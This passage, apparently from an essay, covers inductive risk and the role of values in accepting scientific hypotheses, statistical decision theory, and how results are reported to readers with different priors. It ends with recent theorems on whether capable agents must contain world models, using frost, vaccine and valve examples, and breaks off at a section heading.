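3. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.
5. Scientists therefore make value judgments as part of doing science.

We would want very strong evidence before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and less before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had asked themselves the question in those terms.

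He left it to sociologists to find out whether scientists consciously weigh such consequences. He claimed that any adequate account of scientific method must include this weighing, and that a scientist who does it without noticing is less objective than one who does it openly.

The philosopher Carl Hempel later named the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk". Douglas (2000) explains in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that Hempel denied a value judgment could ever count as evidence. The harm a poisoned drug would do, for example, doesn't make this drug any more or less likely to be poisoned. In Hempel's view, values affect only how much evidence a scientist needs before accepting a hypothesis. A scientist could therefore agree with Rudner and still keep her probabilities separate from her utilities, provided she has probabilities and uses them for something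 other than accepting or rejecting hypotheses.

### Jeffrey's reply

Richard Jeffrey agreed that Rudner's conclusion follows from his premises, but thought the first premise was false. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), Jeffrey imagines that a test on a sample from a lot of polio vaccine makes it probable that the whole lot is free of active virus. Whether the hypothesis is probable enough to accept depends on whether the vaccine is for children or for pet monkeys, and the hypothesis doesn't mention what the vaccine is for.

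Suppose the probability that the lot is safe is 0.99, and the losses are as follows.

| Patients | Loss from withholding the vaccine | Loss from using a contaminated lot | Use the lot if the probability that it is safe is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 1 | 1,000 | 0.999 |
| Monkeys | 1 | 20 | 0.95 |

The thresholds come from the same cost–loss rule a grower uses to decide when to light her heaters. The vet should use the lot and the doctor should not. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis and both of them act on her verdict, the doctor takes an expected loss of 10 to avoid a loss of 1. If she rejects it, the monkeys go without a vaccine that was worth giving them. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because it is too strict for every user with less at stake. A scientific law may bear on thousands of different choices, so nobody could even list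 the losses a mistake about it would cause.

Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should report the probability of 0.99 to both. If she instead judged each use separately, she would be making their decisions as well as doing science.

Jeffrey uses the example of a frozen lake to answer the objection that a doctor must eventually accept a hypothesis, because she can't give a child 99% of an injection. Suppose a skater thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and an afternoon's skating would be as good as a soaking would be bad. Her expected gain is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so she should skate. She can't partly fall in, but she can still bet on the ice, at stakes she didn't choose, without being certain it will hold.

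He admitted that his proposal had serious difficulties. It needs a satisfactory theory of how probable a hypothesis is on given evidence, and even with one, the calculations might be impractical. It is also very unlike ordinary science, where textbooks on electrodynamics state Maxwell's equations as laws, without assigning them a probability.

### Whether a probability has to be accepted too

Rudner had already answered the suggestion that scientists should only work out probabilities. He argued that a scientist who determines that the probability is *p* has accepted the hypothesis that it is *p*, and that accepting hypotheses requires value judgments. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, though he considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious to his view.

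The objection seems to start a regress. If the toxicologist can't simply accept that the probability of harm is 0.04, she may have to say how probable it is that 0.04 is right, and then how probable *that* is.

But having a probability is different from accepting a statement about it, just as someone can be 170 centimetres tall without holding any opinion about her height. Doubts about the number needn't pile up either. Suppose the toxicologist gives a weight of 0.6 to a model on which the probability of harm is 0.02, and 0.4 to a model on which it is 0.07. Her overall probability is

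0.6 × 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.07 = 0.04

If she also doubts the weights, she can average over those doubts in the same way. She always gets a single number, and her calculation never includes how bad it would be to harm anyone.

Rudner's rejoinder is stronger as a point about practice. A toxicologist cannot average over everything that might have gone wrong, so she assumes that her assistants labelled the cages correctly and that the growth under her microscope is what it appears to be. She also has to stop calculating at some point, and when she should stop depends partly on what is at stake. Jeffrey noticed a similar difficulty in the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's theory. In that theory, logic fixes the probability of a hypothesis on given evidence only after someone has chosen one of many possible formulas, a choice Carnap called a practical decision.

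### Three readings of the same slides

Douglas argues that scientists take inductive risks throughout their research, long before they have a hypothesis to accept. Her main case is a study of dioxins, a group of toxic industrial pollutants. Toxicologists at Dow Chemical dosed rats for two years and published the results in 1978. Regulators relied heavily on the study when setting limits for dioxins in the environment. Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, and Douglas gives the number of rats in which they found liver tumours.

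| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

Dow's toxicologists made the first count, a pathologist working for the US Environmental Protection Agency made the second, and a team of seven assembled at the paper industry's request made the third. The seven used a newer classification system but still disagreed on some slides, which they settled by majority vote. A dose of 10 nanograms raised the proportion of rats with tumours by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 count and about 16 in the 1990 count. Maine relaxed its regulations after the 1990 count.

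If pathologists classify every doubtful growth as harmless, dioxins will look safer than they are, and if they classify every one as a tumour, dioxins will look more dangerous. Douglas thinks pathologists should consider which mistake would be worse. Most of the doubtful growths were in the two groups of rats with the highest doses, where the pathologists could recognise the dose from other liver damage. Hiding the doses from them would have helped if doubtful growths had been equally common in every group, since the same bias would then have affected treated and untreated rats alike.

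Jeffrey's proposal works for the slides themselves. If four pathologists see a tumour and three don't, they can report the split. Ten slides that each have a 0.4 probability of showing a tumour then add four to the expected count, whereas a yes-or-no rule would add either ten or none. If the pathologists adjusted the classification to protect the public and the regulator also added his own margin of safety, the harm would be counted twice, as with a shaded frost forecast.

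The proposal is harder to apply to what the counts mean. In all three readings, tumours were clearly more common at 10 and 100 nanograms than in the control group, but not at 1 nanogram. There might be a safe dose. In the 1990 reading, nearly all the livers with tumours at the higher doses also showed signs of poisoning, so the tumours could be a by-product of damage that low doses don't cause. Or the study may have been too small to detect the effect of 1 nanogram. If that dose gives cancer to one rat in a hundred, there is a 60% chance that it affects none of the 50 rats in the group, but the same rate among a million people would mean 10,000 cancers. Countries that assumed a safe dose set their limits about 100 times higher than countries that didn't. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

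A toxicologist could give each interpretation a probability and report the average, but the slides barely constrain these probabilities, and other toxicologists would choose different ones.

Douglas also argues against leaving all consideration of the harm mistakes could do to the people who use the research. Scientists have authority, so others act on what they state, and public officials can't weigh risks that scientists took earlier in the process and never mentioned. This second point gives scientists as much reason to publish the doubtful cases as to resolve them with the public's interests in mind. She accepts that her argument doesn't apply where there is almost no chance of a mistake, or where mistakes would have no effect outside the research, as in her example of work on the coherence of atom beams.

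### Climate models

The philosopher Eric Winsberg argued in 2012 that reporting probabilities cannot remove the influence of values on climate predictions. Programmers have built large climate models over decades and often had to decide what to get right first. A group that cares most about global temperature will make different choices from one that cares most about rainfall. Climate scientists then use these models to calculate probabilities, and the models contain so much code that no one can say how far those choices have shifted any particular probability.

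In 2014 another philosopher, Wendy Parker, replied that Winsberg had exaggerated the effect. Modellers often choose whatever is easiest to program or fastest to run, which has little to do with society's values. She also pointed out that scientists can report a range when they can't justify a precise probability, and a modest change in priorities may not change the range.

The two of them later wrote a paper together that identifies where the values enter. Bayes' rule requires the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which climate scientists have to estimate with a model. Suppose that, according to one model, the observed warming is twice as probable if the climate is highly sensitive to carbon dioxide as if it isn't, but only 1.2 times as probable according to another. A scientist who starts at even odds will give high sensitivity a probability of 0.67 if she uses the first model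 and 0.55 if she uses the second. She updates correctly in both cases, and nobody has consulted their wishes about the climate, but an earlier decision about which errors mattered least helped to determine which model she has.

This is a milder problem than wishful thinking, because a group that wants to predict rainfall accurately isn't hoping for any particular amount of rain. It resembles the bureau's choice between two frost alarms, except that the bureau knows how often each alarm fails and could tell the growers.

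### Official words and cautious ranges

Scientists who advise governments often have to use a prescribed vocabulary. In the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientific advisers, who must fit their results into the form the advice requires.

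Suppose a scientist puts the probability of a damaging rise in sea level at around 0.9 and can't be more precise. A town that would build a sea wall at 0.9 may build one it doesn't need if she writes "very likely", or go without one it does need if she writes "likely". Her evidence doesn't settle which word to use, so she has to consider which mistake would be worse. Another town, which would build at 0.8, learns too little from "likely" to decide.

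Publishing the number would remove most of this difficulty, and the panel's guidance allows authors to do this when they have a number. Steele also strengthens Rudner's reply about accepting probabilities by distinguishing private decisions from public ones. A scientist can privately hold a vague or wavering opinion without affecting anyone, but publishing a figure is an act that affects whoever relies on it.

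Gregor Betz, who defended the ideal of value-free science in 2013, thinks scientists can avoid the problem by hedging. They can report that a result is possible, that it follows from certain assumptions, or that a quantity lies within a wide range. A cautious enough statement is beyond reasonable doubt, so a scientist can assert it without weighing the consequences of being wrong. Douglas's exception for cases with almost no chance of a mistake seems to allow this.

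Hedging makes a report less useful, however. If a forecaster says only that the probability of frost is between 0.2 and 0.6, growers with a cost–loss ratio below 0.2 know they should protect their crops, and those with a ratio above 0.6 know they shouldn't. The growers in between, who most needed a better forecast, can't tell what to do. Critics of Betz also ask how much doubt is reasonable, since that standard may depend on the stakes too. In practice this matters less than it seems, because a range wide enough for a 1-in-1,000 chance of error usually isn't much wider than one for a 1-in-100 chance, so people with very different values could agree on the wider one.

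### Decisions and conclusions

Statisticians were having a similar dispute when Rudner wrote, and he cited one of them, Abraham Wald, as a forerunner. In Wald's theory, every statistical procedure is a rule for making decisions. The statistician lists the states of the world, the possible decisions and the loss from each decision in each state. Then he chooses a rule before seeing the data.

Wald thought that experimenters often have no prior probabilities, so he suggested the minimax criterion, which is to choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Suppose that releasing a bad lot of a drug causes a loss of 100, discarding a good one causes a loss of 10, and a test flags 80% of bad lots and 10% of good ones.

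| Rule | Expected loss if the lot is good | Expected loss if the lot is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Always release | 0 | 100 |
| Release unless flagged | 1 | 20 |
| Release only if flagged | 9 | 80 |
| Never release | 10 | 0 |

Of these four, "never release" has the smallest worst case, even if only one lot in a hundred is bad and the factory would do far better to release everything. Wald also allowed the statistician to choose between rules at random. He proved that, under weak conditions, the minimax rule is the one a Bayesian with the least favourable prior would follow. In this example, that prior puts the probability of a bad lot at 0.31. If releasing a bad lot costs 200 instead of 100, that probability falls to 0.18.

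Someone who follows the minimax rule acts as if she had beliefs about the lot, but those beliefs change with the losses. Jeffrey objected that this treats nature as remarkably sensitive to what people like and dislike. Two experimenters with different values would each act as if the world were arranged to hurt them in particular. He allowed that extreme caution is sometimes wise, but thought we lacked an account of when.

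Ronald Fisher, who invented much of modern statistics, rejected this approach for science. In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) complained that mathematicians with no experience of the natural sciences had mistaken tests of significance for a procedure by which a factory accepts or rejects goods. A factory can work out what a faulty batch will cost, but Fisher thought that in pure research any figure for the loss from a wrong conclusion would be a pretence, and would have no bearing on the strength of the evidence.

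Fisher's opponents replied that he made decisions himself. Neyman (1956), in *Note on an Article by Sir Ronald Fisher*, discusses farm trials that tested several fertilisers at once. In such trials, one fertiliser may work differently in the presence of another, which is called an interaction. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates advised researchers who detected no interaction to analyse the results as if there were none. Neyman had shown in 1935 that, with only three repetitions of each treatment, these trials could easily miss a real interaction, so the advice would often mislead. To judge whether three repetitions were enough, a researcher had to consider how often she would miss a real interaction, which Fisher had said was irrelevant to a test of significance.

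Neyman also traced the idea of assigning losses to errors back to Laplace and Gauss. Gauss compared estimating a quantity to a game of chance in which one can lose but never win. He admitted that nothing in the problem determines how large a loss to assign to each error, so he chose the square of the error as the simplest suitable function. He remarked that Laplace's choice, the size of the error, was no less arbitrary. This partly supports Fisher, because Gauss chose his function for convenience, without knowing how much harm the errors would do to anyone.

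John Tukey, another statistician, thought science needed both decisions and conclusions. Lakens (2022), in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions*, summarises his argument, which Tukey gave as a dinner talk in 1955 and published in 1960. To decide is to act for the present as if something were true. A person can book a holiday for three months' time, as if she will be alive then, and also buy life insurance, as if she will die tomorrow. A conclusion is a statement that scientists accept until unusually strong evidence turns up against it. They reach it without considering its consequences, and others then build on it.

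Tukey's reason for having conclusions was mainly social. Science is extremely decentralised, and scientists can no longer gather in one room to weigh all the evidence and agree on what to do, so they need something brief to pass on. The need for brevity also explains Jeffrey's textbooks. A physicist who had to carry a probability for each of Maxwell's equations through every calculation would do a great deal of work for almost no gain in accuracy.

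Conclusions need a standard of evidence, such as the common 5% or 1% limit on false positives. Any limit balances false positives against false negatives, so Rudner would say that it contains a value judgment. But if a whole field uses one limit, the judgment is the same in every paper, and readers can allow for it. The drawback is that the same limit applies to vaccines and belt buckles, even though mistakes about vaccines can do more harm.

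The line between scientific conclusions and decisions isn't always clear in practice. Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, found the distinction clear enough as a description, but not as a guide to choosing statistical methods. Lakens points out that scientists would like to build only on established conclusions, but often have to decide that an uncertain result is worth building on.

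### Writing for readers with different priors

The probability that Jeffrey's scientist reports depends on her prior, which her readers may not share. Hildreth (1963), in *Bayesian Statisticians and Remote Clients*, listed what a statistician could send to a client when the two can't easily exchange information.

Suppose the results of a trial are four times as probable if a drug works as they would be if it doesn't. A statistician who started at even odds now has a probability of 0.8 that it works. A doctor who started at 0.1 should now be at 0.31, but he can't work this out from the 0.8 unless he also knows the statistician's prior. He can if she reports the ratio of 4 to 1. So it may be best for scientists to tell strangers how much the evidence should change anyone's beliefs, rather than what they themselves believe. The statistician and the doctor still have to agree on the observation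 model that gives the ratio.

Andrews and Shapiro (2021), in *A Model of Scientific Communication*, compare reports of this kind with Wald's decisions. An analyst chooses a rule c that turns data X into a report c(X). Each reader a has her own prior over the unknown θ, and L(d, θ) is the loss from decision d. If readers have to do whatever the report recommends, reader a's expected loss is the *decision risk*:

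R(c) = E[L(c(X), θ)]

If they are free to update on the report and then choose for themselves, it is the *communication risk*:

R*(c) = E[min over d of E[L(d, θ) | c(X)]]

Both averages use the reader's own prior. Readers with different losses fit the same framework if θ is detailed enough.

Suppose governments are deciding how much to subsidise deworming medicine, and they all agree that it can't reduce children's weight. One small trial in 1996 found that treated children gained an average of 0.9 kg and untreated children 1.0 kg. The estimated effect of −0.1 kg is certainly wrong, and 0 is closer to the truth. If the analyst's report is going to set the subsidy, the analyst should change every negative estimate to 0.

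She shouldn't do so if governments will make up their own minds. For example, a government might think the true effect is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5 kg, and the trial might have a standard error of 0.3 kg.

| Trial's estimate | Probability of a 0.5 kg effect, from the estimate itself | Probability of a 0.5 kg effect, if the analyst reports 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 kg | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| −0.6 kg | 0.01 | 0.09 |

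An estimate of −0.6 is much stronger evidence against a real effect than −0.1, and the altered report hides the difference. The altered report is a garbling of the original, so by Blackwell's theorem no government can do better with it than with the original. Researchers behave as this model predicts. Andrews and Shapiro cite a review with four negative estimates of the effect on weight, none of which the original researchers had changed to 0.

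The same thing happens with the James–Stein estimator. When an analyst estimates effects at three or more sites, shrinking all the estimates towards zero with this method reduces the expected total squared error, whatever the true effects are. Although the adjusted estimates are better for making decisions, the raw ones are better to report, because readers can calculate the adjusted estimates from the raw ones but can't always recover the raw ones from the adjusted.

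In another of their examples, several treatments for a disease do equally well in a trial. An analyst choosing on behalf of patients should pick one at random, since any treatment is better than none. An analyst writing for doctors should report a tie, so that a doctor with some other reason to prefer one of the drugs can act on it. Andrews and Shapiro prove that in this setting any rule defensible by one standard is indefensible by the other, meaning that some alternative is at least as good for every reader and better for some.

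The two standards agree if all the readers have the same prior, because the analyst can then report the best decision. They can also agree if the analyst cares only about the reader who fares worst. If the audience is varied enough that any mixture of two readers' priors is also some reader's prior, then under mild conditions the rule that is minimax for decisions is also minimax for communication. Sometimes one decision has to serve everyone, as when a committee chooses where to point a shared telescope, and Wald's approach suits that committee better than Jeffrey's.

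All of this assumes that readers can make full use of what they receive. It also takes the data X as given, so it doesn't help with the rat liver case, where the pathologists disagreed about what the data were.

### Constants for every purpose

The fundamental constants of physics are probably the best example of estimates made without regard to who will use them or how. An international committee, CODATA, reviews the measurements every few years and publishes a recommended value and uncertainty for each constant. Its 2022 value for Newton's gravitational constant is 6.67430 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻², with a standard uncertainty of 0.00015 × 10⁻¹¹ in the same units.

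It combines measurements by least squares, which gives more weight to the more precise ones. If one laboratory measures a quantity as 10.0 ± 0.1 and another as 10.4 ± 0.2, the first gets four times the weight and the combined value is 10.08 ± 0.09. Gauss's choice to minimise squared errors was arbitrary, but it does little harm here, because Laplace's measure of loss leads to the same value if the uncertainty follows a bell curve. Someone for whom errors in one direction are worse, like the peach seller, can work out her own best figure from the two published numbers. If underestimating the gravitational constant were nine times as bad for her as overestimating it, she would use the 90th percentile, which is 6.67449.

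The committee still has to use its judgment. The 16 measurements behind the current value disagree by more than their stated uncertainties can explain, so CODATA multiplied all the uncertainties by 3.9 to bring every measurement within twice its enlarged uncertainty of the recommended value. That limit is a convention and wasn't based on losses to any user. In 1998, the committee raised its uncertainty for the constant from 0.013% to 0.15% after a German laboratory obtained a result 0.6% higher than the accepted value and nobody could explain why. This was hedging, as Betz recommends, and it left everyone with a less informative number for several years.

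Physicists have sometimes understated their uncertainty, even with no particular user in mind. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff compared past measurements of several physical constants with later, better values, and found that the errors too often exceeded what the stated uncertainties allowed.

In 2019 metrologists accepted one value outright when they fixed the Planck constant at exactly 6.62607015 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, because they wanted to define the kilogram by it.

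## Whether success at many goals requires beliefs

CODATA can't know what its users will want the constants for. A single agent is in much the same position if she gathers information today and finds out only tomorrow what she needs it for. An agent with one fixed goal can do well with a model that is false in most respects, as the value-equivalent models showed. Several theorems now limit how well an agent with many goals can do with such a model.

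### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Roger Conant and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In the paper, a regulator observes a system's state and acts on it, and the state and the act together determine an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes the outcome's entropy.

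Suppose a greenhouse is at 20 degrees on mild nights without heating. On cold nights, which are half of all nights, a controller can run the heater on low, which gives 18 degrees, or on high, which gives 20. If it picks a setting at random, the greenhouse will be at 20 degrees on three quarters of all nights and at 18 on the rest, so the entropy of the temperature is 0.81 bits. If it always picks high, the entropy is zero. In general, a regulator that varies between acts with different outcomes in the same state can lower the entropy by sticking to one of them. If the acts have the same outcome, varying them is needless complexity. The best simple regulator therefore does one thing in each state, which is all the proof establishes. Conant and Ashby called such a rule a model of the system.

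John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, thought the paper's title badly misleading. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), he points out that a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model of the system, however complicated the system was. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the system's state perfectly, which leaves the regulator nothing to work out. Low entropy is an odd goal, too, since a greenhouse that is at −10 degrees every night is as predictable as one that is always at 20. In the comments on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025), a reader objected that an ordinary thermostat keeps a room at the right temperature without modelling anything.

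The title's claim can be defended with a weaker definition of "model". Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that if an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within acceptable limits, an observer can always interpret it as having beliefs. Suppose a working thermostat has the heater on only when the room is between 18 and 20 degrees, and off only when it is between 20 and 22. An observer can treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 18 and 20, and this belief will be true and change sensibly with the temperature.

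A doorstop also has beliefs by this standard. It has only one internal state, so its only belief, which never changes, is that the world is in one of the states in which the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues accept that a model like this is trivial, and that it belongs to the observer as much as to the doorstop. Because their theorem covers every good regulator, it is little help in working out which agents need beliefs.

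### Remembering before the goal is known

Wentworth instead kept a demanding definition of a model and looked for conditions that would force an agent to have one. He first assumed that the regulator sees only some evidence about the state and maximises expected utility. Its best act then depends on the evidence only through the posterior. But this shows only that the regulator acts *as if* it had calculated a posterior. A grower with a cost–loss ratio of 0.4 could use a chart that shows when to light the heaters based on the sky. The grower would never need to distinguish a frost probability of 0.5 from one of 0.9, because both are above 0.4 and lead to the same act.

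He then had the evidence arrive in two rounds. After the first round, the agent decides what to remember. The second round determines which "game" she is playing, meaning which acts are good in which states. Memory takes resources, so she keeps as little as she can while still playing every game as well as the full evidence would allow.

If two first-round observations lead to the same posterior, the same act is best after both in every game, so recording which one she saw would waste memory. If they lead to different posteriors, and the best acts differ in at least one game, she must remember something different after each. Otherwise she would play that game the same way after both observations and be wrong after one of them. If every pair of different posteriors has such a game, her possible memories match the possible posteriors one to one.

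For example, a grower might check the sky at dusk but learn the price of fuel only at midnight, when she remembers only what she wrote down. She could lose 100 units.

| Evening | Probability of frost | Best act if protection costs 10 | Best act if protection costs 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0.30 | Protect | Do nothing |
| Cloud and a north wind | 0.30 | Protect | Do nothing |
| Clear sky and very dry air | 0.50 | Protect | Protect |

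If protection always costs 10, she doesn't have to write anything down. If it might cost 40, she needs a note that distinguishes the dry evening from the other two. Without one, she will either pay 40 to avoid an expected loss of 30 on the clear and cloudy evenings, or accept an expected loss of 50 on the dry one. She has no reason to distinguish the clear evening from the cloudy one at any price, because the expected loss is 30 on both.

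Two possible prices divide the probabilities into three ranges: below 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.4, and above 0.4. With *k* possible prices there are *k* + 1 ranges, and she needs to remember only which one contains her probability. Her note has to give the exact probability only if the price could be anything from 0 to 100.

Even then, the note doesn't have to look like a belief. She could write "30% chance of frost" or "light the heaters if it costs less than 30". The second is an instruction, but it contains the same number. Wentworth's theorem determines which evenings her notes must distinguish, but not how she words them.

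The theorem also requires the grower to play perfectly and to keep no more information than she needs. With a large notebook, she could copy down everything she saw at dusk and be ready for any price without having worked out a probability.

### Working out what an agent knows from its choices

Other researchers have dropped the assumption about memory and asked how much an outsider could learn about the world from a capable agent's choices. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, studied an agent whose goal stays the same while someone alters one or more features of its environment. The agent knows what has changed but can't practise before it has to decide.

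Suppose a grower with a cost–loss ratio of 0.4 learns that there is a probability *q* that a machine will fill her orchard with freezing air, which makes frost certain. Otherwise the night will take its natural course, with a probability of frost *p* that an observer wants to find out. The total probability of frost is *q* + (1 − *q*)*p*. If the observer sees that she starts to light her heaters when *q* reaches 1/7, then

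1/7 + (6/7)*p* = 0.4

and *p* is 0.3. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all decision problems where the agent's act doesn't itself affect the environment, an observer can go much further. If the agent decides optimally after every such change and every random mixture of changes, its choices determine which features of the environment cause which others, and with what probabilities, for all the features that bear on its utility. If its choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the recovered model are roughly proportional to the shortfall.

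Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have all had an unfamiliar treatment. To assess them well without a period of trial and error, she has to know how the treatment affects their diseases and how the diseases cause their symptoms. She can then use this causal model to pursue any other goal that depends on the same features. However, the argument makes the very strong assumption that an agent copes with every possible change to its environment, which few agents do. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with fewer changes would reveal only part of the model.

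### Either-or goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals. The agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching a pump, switching it on and then reaching the gate, or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth.

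Suppose an orchard robot has a sticky valve that opens on 30% of pushes. An observer who doesn't know this figure tells the robot to push the valve 20 times. The robot's first move commits it to one of two outcomes, at most *k* openings or more than *k*, and it succeeds if that outcome occurs. When *k* is 5, there is a 42% chance of at most 5 openings, so a good robot commits to "more than 5". When *k* is 6, there is a 61% chance of at most 6, so it commits to "at most 6". The observer sees the robot's choice switch when *k* reaches 6, and estimates the probability as 6/20, or 0.30.

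A robot that has to choose well for 20 pushes doesn't need to know whether the probability is 0.30 or 0.32, because the switch comes at 6 either way. For 200 pushes, it would come at 60 or 64. Longer goals therefore require more accurate knowledge. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent achieves every goal of depth *n* or less at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, an observer can recover the probability P of any transition with an error of at most

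√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 at a depth of 101 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,001. Rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the bound at a depth of 101 is 0.015, which is larger than P, so the agent may not know whether the event is rare or impossible.

An agent with a one-step goal, which depends only on the next state, needs to know which act is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. It would choose the same act whether the chances were 0.3 and 0.2 or 0.9 and 0.8. Richens and colleagues proved that the choices of a perfect one-step agent are not enough to usefully bound any transition probability. The either-or goals avoid this problem by making the agent compare two groups of outcomes of the same act.

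The theorem requires the agent to do reasonably well at every goal up to the given depth, which real agents don't. Richens and colleagues therefore trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 possible acts, and all of them failed completely at some goals. The model recovered from their choices was still accurate on average, and its average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals.

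A single goal requires much less knowledge, but still some. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) shows that an optimal policy for one reward contains *n* log *m* bits of information about an environment with *n* states and *m* acts, provided the reward isn't the same everywhere. With 20 states and 5 acts, this is about 46 bits, while a full model has 1,900 independent probabilities.

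### Agents that do well on average

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the requirement to do well at every goal with a limit on average regret, which here means the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. His agents may also choose at random. The proof treats each either-or goal as a bet. If the event in question has a probability that differs from 1/2 by *m*, and the agent picks the wrong side with probability *w*, its regret is

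w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

| Probability of the event | Regret if the agent is always wrong | How often it can be wrong with a regret of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 4% |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 9% |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 76.5% |

An agent with low regret must therefore be right about lopsided bets, but it can answer close ones almost arbitrarily. This makes the recovered model only slightly less accurate, because most of the bets about the valve are lopsided. Only values of *k* near the switching point give close bets, and their share of the total shrinks as the number of pushes grows.

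To turn this into a bound, Nayebi picks a cutoff γ and counts a bet as lopsided if *m* is at least γ. The average error in the recovered probabilities is then at most

t/√n + (average regret)/c

plus a small term that shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Here *n* is the number of attempts, c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ) and t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)). The first part allows for close bets and the second for mistakes on lopsided ones. If γ is 0.3, then t is 2 and c is 0.75, so with 10,000 attempts and an average regret of 0.03 the bound is about 0.02 + 0.04 = 0.06. With a single attempt, the first part is at least 1 whatever the cutoff, and the bound is useless.

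An average error of 0.06 is large for an environment with 20 states. The probabilities of moving to each state average 1/20, so a "model" that set all of them to zero would have an average error of only 0.05. The bound guarantees a useful model of a large environment only if the agent's average regret is very low.

### When the agent can't see everything

Richens and colleagues left open what an agent must know if it can't observe the state directly. Nayebi addresses this with bets on what the agent will observe if it carries out a given series of acts. An agent with low average regret must still bet correctly when the probability is far from 1/2, but a bet at even odds shows only which side of 1/2 a probability is on. An agent that thinks an event has a probability of 0.6 and one that thinks 0.9 will both bet on it.

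To recover the number, an observer can have the agent compare the event with lotteries, as in Savage's method. With *K* lotteries whose chances of winning are evenly spaced, the average squared error is at most

2 × (average regret) + 1/(4K²)

With ten lotteries and a regret of 0.01, this is 0.0225, for a typical error of up to 0.15.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, keeps the goals of Richens and colleagues, which are about the real state of the environment, and proves that the agent's choices reveal the transition probabilities even if the agent can't observe anything. The agent may also choose at random, as long as it achieves each goal more than half as often as the best possible agent would. An agent could reach exactly half that rate by tossing a coin for every either-or question, and its choices would then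 reveal nothing about these probabilities.

The theorem is that if a blind agent somehow made good choices, those choices would reveal the probabilities. This sounds absurd because a blind agent has no way to learn about its surroundings, but the theorem doesn't cover how the agent could learn. The agent needs knowledge only for its first move, because the goals have no deadline and it can then act at random until it completes enough attempts. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if speed mattered. It does fail if the goals are about observations, because a blind agent then doesn't need to know anything about the hidden states to achieve whatever is achievable.

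Nayebi also proves a result about memory. Suppose two nights look identical at midnight, but because of what happened at dusk, the probability of frost is 0.8 on one and 0.2 on the other. An agent that remembers the same thing on both nights must bet on frost with the same probability, *b*, on both. Its regret is then 0.75(1 − *b*) on the first night and 0.75*b* on the second. The average is 0.375 whatever *b* is, so an agent with low regret can't confuse such nights often. Unlike Wentworth's theorem, Nayebi's result doesn't require perfect play or minimal memory.

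In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a similar theorem and test it in a small simulated maze. An agent walks along a corridor to a fork, where it has to go up or down depending on its goal. In half the episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one. They trained each kind of agent eight times.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of a simple classifier in telling from the agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped, after it had tried one |
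|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Keeps the last three steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent network that sees positions and its own acts | 78% | 100% |

When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance for any of them, because nothing in the corridor shows whether the controls are swapped. Agents with memory then learned whether their controls were swapped, as the theorem requires. A recurrent network that was told whether the controls were swapped still succeeded only 78% of the time, so the other agents' failures probably had more to do with training than with missing information.

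Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict the next position from the agent's internal state and its act. For the recurrent network that saw only positions, these predictions were wrong 17% of the time at the fork, while always guessing the most common next position was wrong 46% of the time. For the agent that kept three steps, the figures were 33% and 47%. So among the agents with memory, the one that succeeded most often was not the one whose internal state best predicted the effects of its acts.

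### What these theorems force

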